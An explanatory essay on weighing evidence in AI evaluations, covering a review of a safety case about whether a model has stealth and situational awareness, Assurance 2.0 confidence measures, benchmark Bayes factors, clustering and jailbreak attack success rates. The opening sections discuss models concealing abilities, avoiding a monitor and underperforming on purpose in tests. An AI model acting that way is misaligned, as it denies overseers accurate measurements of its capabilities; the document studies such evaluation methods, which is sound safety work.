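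In practice, the reviewers used only two of the grades:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good test of the capability | moderate | weak |
| The model does poorly on the tasks | moderate | moderate |
| The model lacks the capability that matters in deployment | weak | weak |

### One set of results, two rival hypotheses

The last two rows of the table rest on the same test results, but their grades differ because each claim is compared with a different alternative. A calculation with invented numbers shows this, assuming that a model without the capability does poorly on the tasks 95% of the time.

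The narrow claim is that the model cannot reliably do what the tasks require. If the rival claim is true and the model reliably can, it would do poorly perhaps 10% of the time. If we take the chance of poor results under the narrow claim to be 95%, such results have a likelihood ratio of 95/10, or 9.5, in favour of that claim.

The broad claim is that the model lacks the capability in deployment. The rival claim is that it has the capability, but a model that does might still do poorly on these tasks. Barrett and colleagues point out that the stealth tests mainly examined the model by itself, whereas a deployed model may have tools and other software around it. Most of the situational awareness tests lasted one session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over many sessions. If 40% of capable models would do poorly 95% of the time for such reasons, as often as models without the capability,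 and the other 60% would do so 10% of the time, then capable models would do poorly 44% of the time on average. The likelihood ratio falls to 95/44, or about 2.2.

As with models that hide an ability, longer tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the ratio could not rise above 2.5. A higher ratio would require tests that include the tools, memory and accumulated information of a real deployment.

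The reviewers reasoned similarly about individual tasks. They gave most weight to two that directly tested concealment and avoiding a monitor, because a stealthy model should have done better on both. They gave less weight to failure on a long strategic task, because a model that is merely bad at planning would fail it too.

The reviewers' grade for the situational awareness results is hard to justify by their own test. They judged the results only moderately more expected under the narrow claim than under rival explanations such as poor use of tools. But a model that fails because it uses tools badly also cannot reliably do what the tasks require, so that explanation is consistent with the narrow claim and competes only with the broad one. Better reasons for doubt would be that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability or that the model underperformed on purpose, both of which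 the reviewers raise elsewhere.

### Confirmation measures in Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues followed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases by Robin Bloomfield, who also co-wrote the review, and John Rushby. Since they introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method has required evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe several measures of how well evidence E supports a claim C. One is Good's weight of evidence. Another, which they credit to Keynes, is:

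Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Unlike Good's measure, this one depends on the prior probability. By Bayes' theorem, log [P(C | E) / P(C)] equals log [P(E | C) / P(E)], so assessors can ask an expert for both pairs of probabilities and point out any inconsistency.

Experts may answer in words, which Bloomfield and Rushby replace with representative probabilities: "certain" (1), "very confident" (0.99), "confident" (0.9), "neutral" (0.5), "surprised" (0.1) and "very surprised" (0.01). In their example, an expert moves from neutral to confident about a claim, which scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure. They call this "rather lukewarm" and suggest checking it with another measure. The table compares that change with two others, using logarithms to base 10:

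| Change in belief | Keynes | Good | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral to confident | 0.26 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Neutral to very confident | 0.30 | 2.00 | 99 |
| Surprised to neutral | 0.70 | 0.95 | 9 |

The score of 0.26 looks low mainly because an expert who starts at neutral can never score above 0.30 on Keynes's measure, even by becoming certain. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the measures can rank evidence differently, but expect them to agree when the evidence is strong. The table contains a counterexample, because Keynes's measure is higher for a likelihood ratio of 9 than for one of 99. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to part of a safety case about cyber misuse, says there is value in having experts consider several measures. Using several is useful for prompting questions, but their scores are not interchangeable.

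Assurance 2.0 also separates claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful". Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These measurements did not show that armour on the fuselage would save the most planes, because many planes with heavy engine damage had never returned. Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where the returning planes had no holes. Poor results on DeepMind's tasks are likewise a measurement, and the useful claim is about deployment.

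The method offers a way to think about overlapping evidence too. For a second item of evidence E₂ after a first item E₁:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The second item adds most when, given the first, it would be unlikely unless the claim were true. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks are variations on one pattern. After a model has failed eight of them, a ninth failure is expected whether or not the claim is true, so both probabilities on the right are close to 1 and the failure adds almost no evidence.

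### Why the reviewers published no ratios

Barrett and colleagues give three reasons for leaving out numbers. The likelihoods would be highly subjective, the items of evidence overlap, and more precise arithmetic would not settle the main disputes, which are about what the tests measure and whether the results carry over to deployment.

Two team members did the grading. They found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend the grading to other reviewers if time permits.

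The outputs may have mattered little because the review found problems elsewhere in the argument. Even strong evidence that a model lacks stealth would not show that it is safe if severe harm doesn't require stealth. The reviewers cite a faulty software update by the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024, which disrupted 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Nobody had to hide anything for that to happen. (Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital over $460 million, falls short of the $1 billion they themselves set as the threshold for severe financial harm.)

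Other users of the method are moving towards numbers. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a way to calculate how probable a whole argument makes its conclusion.

### Judged numbers in process tracing

Political scientists face a similar problem in process tracing, where they test explanations of a single case, such as the fall of a democracy, by checking how well each one fits documents and interviews. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman ask researchers to judge the strength of each observation in decibels, which are the same as decibans, and add up the values.

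López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, show how much such judgements can matter. In their invented example, a researcher wants to know whether elites or weak institutions brought an authoritarian leader to power. Nine observations favour the first explanation, including a secret memo that describes the elites' plan, and three favour the second. The researcher and a critic agree on this count but not on the strength of the evidence:

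| | Researcher | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for each ordinary observation | 5 | 1.5 |
| Ratio for the memo | 50 | 2 |
| Combined ratio for elites | 156,250 | 15.2 |

The results differ by a factor of about 10,000. Because both sides gave numbers, readers can see where the difference comes from. The memo accounts for a factor of 25 and the ordinary observations for about 411, so arguing further about the memo alone would not resolve most of the disagreement.

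López and colleagues propose to avoid judging strength by using only the count. They suppose that the twelve observations come from a larger pool of evidence that the researcher might have found. If elites were responsible, more than half of the pool should favour that explanation. If institutions were, at most half should. They then calculate two Bayes factors:

- **Uniform weights:** every share of the pool that fits a hypothesis is equally plausible. The observed count has a probability of 14.7% under the first hypothesis and 0.71% under the second, for a Bayes factor of 20.7.
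- **Worst case:** the first hypothesis stays the same, but exactly half of the pool favours elites under the second. This is the share most favourable to the rival, and it gives the count a probability of 5.4%. The Bayes factor is 2.7.

A researcher may set the rival aside if the first Bayes factor is at least 20 and the second is above 1. The example only just passes, and would fail if the search were 1% more likely to find an observation favouring elites than one favouring institutions. A correlation of 0.02 between observations would also lower the first Bayes factor to 13.8, and a correlation of 0.30 would lower it to 2.2, below the worst case. The range therefore covers uncertainty about the rival's share of the pool but not about the other assumptions.

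Counting each task separately can badly exaggerate the strength of overlapping evidence. If a model failed all eleven of DeepMind's situational awareness tasks, the same formulas would give Bayes factors of 4,095 and 341 for the claim that it would fail most tasks of this kind. Treating the nine similar tasks as one would leave three failures and reduce the Bayes factors to 15 and 3.75. None of these figures would be evidence about how the model behaves in deployment.

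A decisive document also counts the same as any other. López and colleagues let researchers count one observation as several, which brings back the judgement they had removed. In one of six published studies they re-analysed, seven observations favoured the main explanation and four favoured its rival, giving Bayes factors of 4.2 and 0.83. Counting one revealing letter as ten observations raised them to 277 and 20.5. Counting it as five would have been enough to pass, so readers can see how much weight they have to give the letter.

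### Whether words are more honest

The reviewers' caution is reasonable. The ratio of 2.2 in the invented calculation above depends on an unmeasured guess that 40% of capable models would do poorly on the tasks anyway. Readers might mistake a printed ratio for a measurement and multiply it by others that rest on the same guess. For a similar reason, the forensic regulator for England and Wales forbids turning labels based only on experience into numbers.

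But two reviewers can use the same words and disagree without noticing. Both might write "weak confirmation" when one means a ratio of 1.5 and the other means a ratio of 8. Starting from even odds, the first would end at a probability of 60% and the second at 89%. Readers may also take "weak confirmation" as evidence against the claim, as participants in Martire's experiments did with "weak or limited" support.

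Barrett and colleagues make their grades easier to check by giving reasons, which a bare ratio would lack. However, for four of the six grades, the short reason covers only what to expect if the claim is true. The test also requires reviewers to judge how expected the evidence would be if the claim were false, and a reviewer who has to write down a ratio has to make both judgements.

Geneticists could later assign numbers to their verbal grades because they had fixed rules for combining the grades and thousands of known variants to check the numbers against. Reviewers of safety cases have no comparable rules or known cases, so they would have to label their numbers as guesses. In the invented calculation, they could say that between 20% and 60% of capable models might do poorly on the tasks anyway, which gives a ratio between 3.5 and 1.6. That range is no more precise than "weak confirmation",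 but a reader who thinks the share is 80% can work out that the ratio should be 1.2.

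## Comparing Bayes factors between capability evaluation suites

Suppose a new model beats an older one on a programming suite and on a chemistry suite, and evaluators report a Bayes factor of 10 for each result. Each factor multiplies the odds between its own two hypotheses by 10. The two leads may still differ in size, and the new model may have improved more in one subject than in the other. To compare the leads or the improvements, readers need to know which hypotheses the evaluators tested and what the suites measure.

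### A five-point lead

Suppose models A and B both score near 70% on a suite, and A leads by 5 percentage points. The evaluators compare two exact hypotheses, that A's true accuracy is 5 points higher and that the two are equal. Each model answers its own random sample of *n* independent items. The likelihood ratio follows in three steps:

1. Each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the accuracy. The variance of the lead is the sum of the two, SE² = 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or 0.42/*n* when *p* is 0.7.
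2. The lead is approximately normally distributed. If the observed lead is *d*, the ratio for a true lead of δ against no lead is exp[δ(*d* − δ/2)/SE²].
3. When the observed lead equals δ, this simplifies to exp[*n*δ²/(4*p*(1 − *p*))].

With a lead of 0.05, the ratio is exp(1.19), or 3.3, for 400 items and exp(5.95), or 385, for 2,000.

These figures assume independent items, but many suites have items in clusters, such as 25 questions about each of 80 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Statisticians measure the loss of information by the design effect:

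design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With 25 questions per passage and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Dividing 2,000 by 3.4 gives an effective sample size of 588, and the ratio falls to 5.8.

| Items per model | Effective sample size | Likelihood ratio | 95% interval for A's lead, in points |
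|---|---|---|---|
| 400, independent | 400 | 3.3 | −1.4 to 11.4 |
| 2,000, independent | 2,000 | 385 | 2.2 to 7.8 |
| 2,000, clustered | 588 | 5.8 | −0.2 to 10.2 |

Evaluators who ignored the clusters would overstate the ratio 67-fold. They can also understate it by ignoring the correlation between the two models' results. If both models answer the same items, their results usually correlate, because hard items tend to be hard for both. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the lead, which raises the ratio for 400 independent items from 3.3 to 10.8.

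Leads of very different sizes can give the same ratio. Near 70% accuracy, a 10-point lead on 193 independent items gives a ratio of 10, and so does a 2-point lead on 4,835.

### Differences that matter

Bayes factors from suites of different lengths can be compared if the suites test the same pair of hypotheses about the same ability. A Bayes factor of 385 is then stronger evidence than one of 3.3, even if the only reason for the difference is that the first suite has more items. Suites with clustered items can also be compared, provided that the evaluators account for the clustering.

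Likelihood ratios and Bayes factors can't be compared directly when their hypotheses differ. If one model leads another by 5 points on 2,000 independent items, the likelihood ratio is 385 for "5 points better" over "equal", but only 45 for "2 points better" over "equal". The Bayes factor also depends on the prior distribution over the size of the lead. It is 140 if every lead from 0 to 10 points is equally plausible, and 47 if the range extends to 30 points.

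Scoring rules and elicitation effort can change what a score means. A model that solves a task in 30% of single attempts will solve it at least once in 97% of sets of ten independent attempts. Kaur points out that a measured harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol as well as on the model. Kaur's audit assumes the same harm rates for all eight safety suites, so this assumption does not make the suites measure the same thing.

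Contamination, where a model has seen test items in training, can give one model a lead over another of equal ability. Suppose A and B would both score 70% on unfamiliar items, but A has memorized one item in six and so scores 75%. On 2,000 independent items, the ratio of 385 correctly supports the claim that A scores higher on this suite, but it is not evidence that A is better at new problems.

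An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing these rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the reported rates must validly measure those quantities (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues' example of a failure of conceptual coherence is a published comparison of two attacks, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack was allowed 392 responses to each request, and the second was allowed one. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unaltered harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers more varied. This succeeded for 83% of requests, close to the 88% that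 another study reported for its best attack on that model, though the two studies used different judges.

Measurement validity can fail when a judge, usually another model, makes different errors on different systems. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is:

reported rate = true-positive rate × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

Suppose two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge correctly flags 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, which gives a reported rate of 60%. On the second, it correctly flags 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 46%. With 400 independent responses from each system, the likelihood ratio favoring a 14-point difference over no difference would be about 2,600. More responses would increase this ratio, even though the systems are equally vulnerable.

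The prompts can also fail to test what they are meant to. In one set of ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Capability suites can have similar problems. For example, a programming suite might mostly test whether a model formats its answers correctly.

### Why correlated factors do not multiply

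If both suites have a factor of 10 for "A is better", it is tempting to multiply them and report 100. The correct rule for two results D₁ and D₂ is:

combined ratio = ratio for D₁ × P(D₂ | D₁, H₁) / P(D₂ | D₁, H₂)

The last term equals the second suite's own ratio only if, under each hypothesis, the first result gives no information about the second.

A high correlation between two suites' scores across many models does not by itself prevent us from multiplying their likelihood ratios. Two random halves of a long exam correlate strongly across students because both measure the same knowledge. Among students with the same level of knowledge, however, luck on one half doesn't predict luck on the other, so likelihood ratios between exact levels of knowledge can be multiplied.

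Evidence from two suites can overlap when something the hypotheses don't specify affects both scores. Suppose the hypotheses concern knowledge of chemistry, but both suites also reward careful reading of instructions. A model that reads carefully may lead on both without knowing more chemistry. After its lead on the first suite, a lead on the second is less surprising under either hypothesis, so it adds less evidence than it would alone.

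If each lead alone has a ratio of 10, and each observed lead matches the hypothesized one, the combined ratio is 10 to the power 2/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the errors in the two leads. The combined ratio is 100 when the errors are independent, 21.5 when *r* is 0.5 and 11.3 when *r* is 0.9. For ten such suites, the exponent is 10 divided by a design effect of 1 + 9*r*. When *r* is 0.5, the ten suites have a combined ratio of 66, whereas multiplying their individual ratios would give 10 billion.

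### How much benchmarks have in common

Several studies from 2026 find that one common factor explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that, among leading models, the first principal component (the weighted combination of scores that varies most) accounts for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for five benchmarks, but with only 19 models.

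These percentages depend on the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis treats all variance as shared, including each benchmark's own measurement error. Latent factor models estimate that error separately. The 75% figure comes from a factor analysis, so one factor's dominance is not just a result of using principal component analysis.

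*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) summarizes the overlap as an effective number of dimensions. If λᵢ is the share of variance in component *i*, this number is 1/Σλᵢ². Two equal components give 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give 1.2. The six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, have an effective number of dimensions of only 1.7. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a correlation of 0.96.

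Larger collections of benchmarks are more varied, but not in proportion to their size. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a search through 54 benchmarks that added the least redundant one at each step. After the search had chosen 12, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of them.

Evaluators cannot use these figures as the error correlation *r*, because the figures mix real differences in ability with shared errors and depend on which models are in the sample. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.50 between MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (multistep reasoning) across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge. Some pairs of benchmarks can therefore be nearly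 uncorrelated even when there is a common factor.

To estimate *r*, evaluators would have to compare what remains of the scores after accounting for the ability named in the hypotheses. Without an estimate, they can report each suite's Bayes factor separately or fit one statistical model to all the results.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, takes the second approach. It uses hierarchical models, in which estimates for related groups of items inform one another. In the simplest version, each domain has its own success rate, and the number of correct answers in that domain follows a binomial distribution. The log-odds of these rates come from a normal distribution around an overall mean. A larger version has levels for models, domains and individual benchmarks.

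This structure produces partial pooling. A benchmark's estimate depends mostly on its own results, but the model pulls it towards the average for its domain. The pull is stronger when the benchmark has few items, so a few lucky answers have less effect.

The first dataset covers GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks. Two test coding, with 257 and 1,000 items, and two test reasoning, with 3,270 and 3,498 items. Claude's estimated success rate was 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all items would be about 78%, because most of the items test reasoning. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains. This is a reasonable summary if coding and reasoning matter equally, an assumption that can't be tested with these data.

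The second dataset contains 11,650 attempts by four models at the 165 tasks of GAIA, which tests AI agents, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1. If all ten attempts at each task had the same result, the design effect would be 10, and 1,650 attempts would be only as informative about success on new tasks of the same kind as one attempt at each of the 165 tasks. Luettgau and colleagues therefore let each task have its own success rate, which fitted the results better than assuming a common rate.

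HiBayES pools estimates rather than multiplying Bayes factors. It compares statistical models by WAIC, an estimate of how well each would predict new data, and compares AI models by their 95% intervals. Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI models as different if their intervals don't overlap, as equivalent if one interval lies wholly inside the other, and the result as inconclusive if the intervals overlap partly.

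That last rule is unsafe. With a uniform prior, 7 correct answers out of 10 give an interval from about 39% to 89%. That range contains the whole interval for a model that scores 75% on 2,000 items, but the two models' true accuracies could easily differ by 20 points.

Pooling also does not completely solve the problem of correlated suites. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary lists estimating correlations across related tasks and domains as a possible future extension.

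### Many Bayes factors in one score

A benchmark from 2026 does combine Bayes factors from different studies, by averaging rather than multiplying. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, test whether language models can stand in for people in psychology experiments. They reconstructed 12 published studies with 45 hypotheses and ran them on ten models, each with four ways of describing the simulated participants. The score for each of these 40 configurations takes four steps:

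1. For each statistical test, compute the Bayes factor *B* for an effect, once from the human results and once from the simulated ones.
2. Assume even prior odds and convert each factor to a probability, *B*/(1 + *B*).
3. Calculate the probability that the two conclusions agree. If the probabilities of an effect are π₁ for humans and π₂ for the simulation, this is π₁π₂ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂). Most hypotheses predict a direction, so the full version treats an effect in the opposite direction as a third possibility.
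4. Average the results within each hypothesis, then within each study, and then over the 12 studies.

An earlier version, *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), gives an example. The human results of one study have a Bayes factor of about 100 million, so the probability of an effect is almost 1. A simulation with a factor of 0.15 gives a probability of 0.13, and the agreement is therefore also 0.13. (The paper prints 0.20, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

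The rankings barely changed when Liu and colleagues varied the width of the prior over a twofold range for the two most common types of test. The rank correlation with the original ranking stayed at 0.998 or higher, and no score moved by more than 0.007. Prior odds of 3 to 1 or 1 to 3 had more effect, but the correlation was still at least 0.95.

Despite this stability, a wide prior can still reverse a single borderline result. Converting Bayes factors to probabilities compresses the differences between large ones, so halving a factor of 1,000 lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.998, while halving a factor of 2 lowers it from 0.67 to 0.50. The benchmark uses well-established human effects, and more than half of its agreement scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so few results were close enough to the middle for the prior to matter. A suite full of borderline results could be much more sensitive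 to the prior.

The averaging rule may matter more than the prior. Within each finding, the earlier version averaged agreement on the log-odds scale, which gives extreme results more influence. For two tests with agreement of 0.999 and 0.5, the newer rule gives 0.75 and the earlier one 0.97. GPT-5 Nano with detailed backstories ranked ninth in the earlier version and first in the newer one, although the versions may also differ in other ways.

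The top final score, 0.589, is the expected share of tests on which simulated and human conclusions agree, with each study weighted equally. Averages of this kind suit a leaderboard and don't exaggerate the evidence when studies overlap, but they are not Bayes factors, so multiplying prior odds by them would not give posterior odds.

### Common scales of ability

Putting models and suites on one scale of ability is a different task from putting evidence on one scale. Item response models, which come from educational testing, do this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item or benchmark. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use the curve:

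expected score = Φ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the score rises with ability, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so a benchmark hardly separates models that score in those ranges.

The research organisation Epoch AI builds its capabilities index in a similar way, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It is therefore an interval scale, like Celsius. If the statistical model is right, readers can compare differences between scores but not ratios, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

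Other scales are based on the tasks, such as demand-level scales, which rate how much of a particular ability each task requires. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time has a natural zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but doubling the horizon doesn't make a model twice as capable in every sense.

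None of these numbers measures the strength of evidence. An index value of 150 means the same level of ability whether it is estimated from five benchmarks or fifty, though using fifty would usually make the estimate more precise.

An ability scale can let evaluators test the same pair of hypotheses on different suites. Near 70% accuracy, a 5-point lead corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 in log-odds. In a simple item response model, the same gap produces a lead of only 0.7 points on an easier suite where both models score near 97%. Evaluators can therefore test "model A is 0.24 log-odds more able than model B" against "the two models are equally able" on both suites. If each model answers 2,000 independent items per suite and the observed leads match the expected ones, the likelihood ratio for the first hypothesis over the second is 385 on the harder suite and 2.3 on the nearly saturated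 one.

The two ratios are now comparable because both concern the same gap in ability. The easy suite provides less evidence because it hardly separates the models. If the errors on the two suites are independent, the evaluators can multiply the ratios to get about 880.

This works only if one number describes ability well enough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* accepts that one number cannot capture everything, and cites an analysis that found a second component, which its author called "Claudiness" because Claude models are often strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. If a model with this profile is compared with a rival, a coding suite might favour the hypothesis that it is more able, and a vision suite the hypothesis that it is less able. Multiplying the two ratios could then suggest that the models do not differ, even though they differ in both coding and vision.

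Duplicated benchmarks can also distort an ability estimate. Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks to a collection of 148 and recalculated the model ranking. When all benchmarks had equal weight, models moved by an average of 1.95 places. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63. Such weights limit a benchmark's influence, but they are not estimates of effective sample size, because two benchmarks with similar descriptions may still provide independent measurements.

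### Reporting estimates with intervals

Many evaluators would do better to report the size of a lead and its uncertainty than a Bayes factor alone. An estimate of 5 points with an interval from 2.2 to 7.8 shows how large the lead might be, which a Bayes factor of 385 does not. Readers can also use the estimate and its standard error to calculate likelihood ratios for other exact hypotheses.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend replacing pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, with Bayesian estimates that have intervals. On two mathematics contests, rankings based on these estimates settled after an average of about 44 and 27 attempts per question, compared with 70 and 49 for pass@k. With a uniform prior, the estimates rank models in the same order as average accuracy, so the rankings settle sooner because pass@k was dropped, while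 the Bayesian calculation adds the intervals.

The simple rule of declaring no winner while the models' intervals overlap can be too strict. If two models are tested on 2,000 independent items each and score near 70%, with one ahead by 3.5 points, their separate 95% intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 6.3 points and excludes zero. Evaluators comparing two models should therefore report an interval for the difference.

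Intervals don't make points comparable between suites, as the nearly saturated suite shows. They have the same problems with clustering and contamination as Bayes factors, and they don't show how far to move the odds between two specific hypotheses. Evaluators who need this information can also report the Bayes factor, along with its hypotheses, any prior distribution and the effective sample size.

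### Testing the ratios with reference models

Evaluators can check a suite's ratios against models whose capability is known. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) use reference models to calculate ratios, but not to check them. They gave six OpenAI models 50 questions, ten times each, and recorded how often each model passed each question. The models' average pass rates ranged from 14% to 82%. For a new model, they calculated how probable its answers would be if its capability lay between each pair of neighbouring reference models.

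The method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, the most likely interval for each of five new models had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer questions, the highest probability was below 50%.

Xiao and colleagues measured pass rates instead of assuming them, but ten attempts are too few to measure very low or very high rates. When a reference model failed all ten, they set its pass rate to 1%, although the true rate could be as high as 26%. If a second reference model passes that question half the time, a single pass by the new model would favour the second reference model over the first by 50 to 1, when the correct ratio might be only 2 to 1. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the questions are independent, and rank the reference models by their scores on the same 50 questions. Their results therefore place a new model relative to the reference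 models on these questions, but don't show that the suite measures a wider capability.

Evaluators could start with a test that needs no outside knowledge of capability. They could split a 4,000-item suite randomly in half, keeping each passage's questions together, and compare a model's scores on the two halves. Any lead must be due to chance. If the items are independent and accuracy is near 70%, the likelihood ratio favoring a 5-point lead over no lead should reach 10 in about 0.8% of comparisons. If the design effect is 3.4 but the evaluators ignore it, the ratio will reach 10 in almost 10% of comparisons. Repeating the split many times would reveal the mistake.

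Evaluators could create a known lead by splitting a model's answers into two halves and marking a random one in fourteen of the correct answers in one half as wrong, which lowers that half's expected score from 70% to 65%. Such tests check the statistics, but not whether a higher score means greater capability.

To check a suite's ratios as forensic scientists do on known cases, evaluators need reference models that other evidence, such as success or failure at real work, has already shown to have or lack the capability. Results with a ratio of 10, for example, should occur ten times as often among the capable models as among the others. Classifying the reference models by their scores on a similar suite would make the test partly circular.

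The main obstacle to comparing suites is the small number of models. Suppose 10 of 20 capable models reach a certain score and none of 20 incapable ones do. The true rate among incapable models could still be 14%, which would make the likelihood ratio for reaching that score only 3.6. Twenty versions of one model would provide even less information, since they share most of their training. Current reference models may also be a poor guide to a much stronger model.
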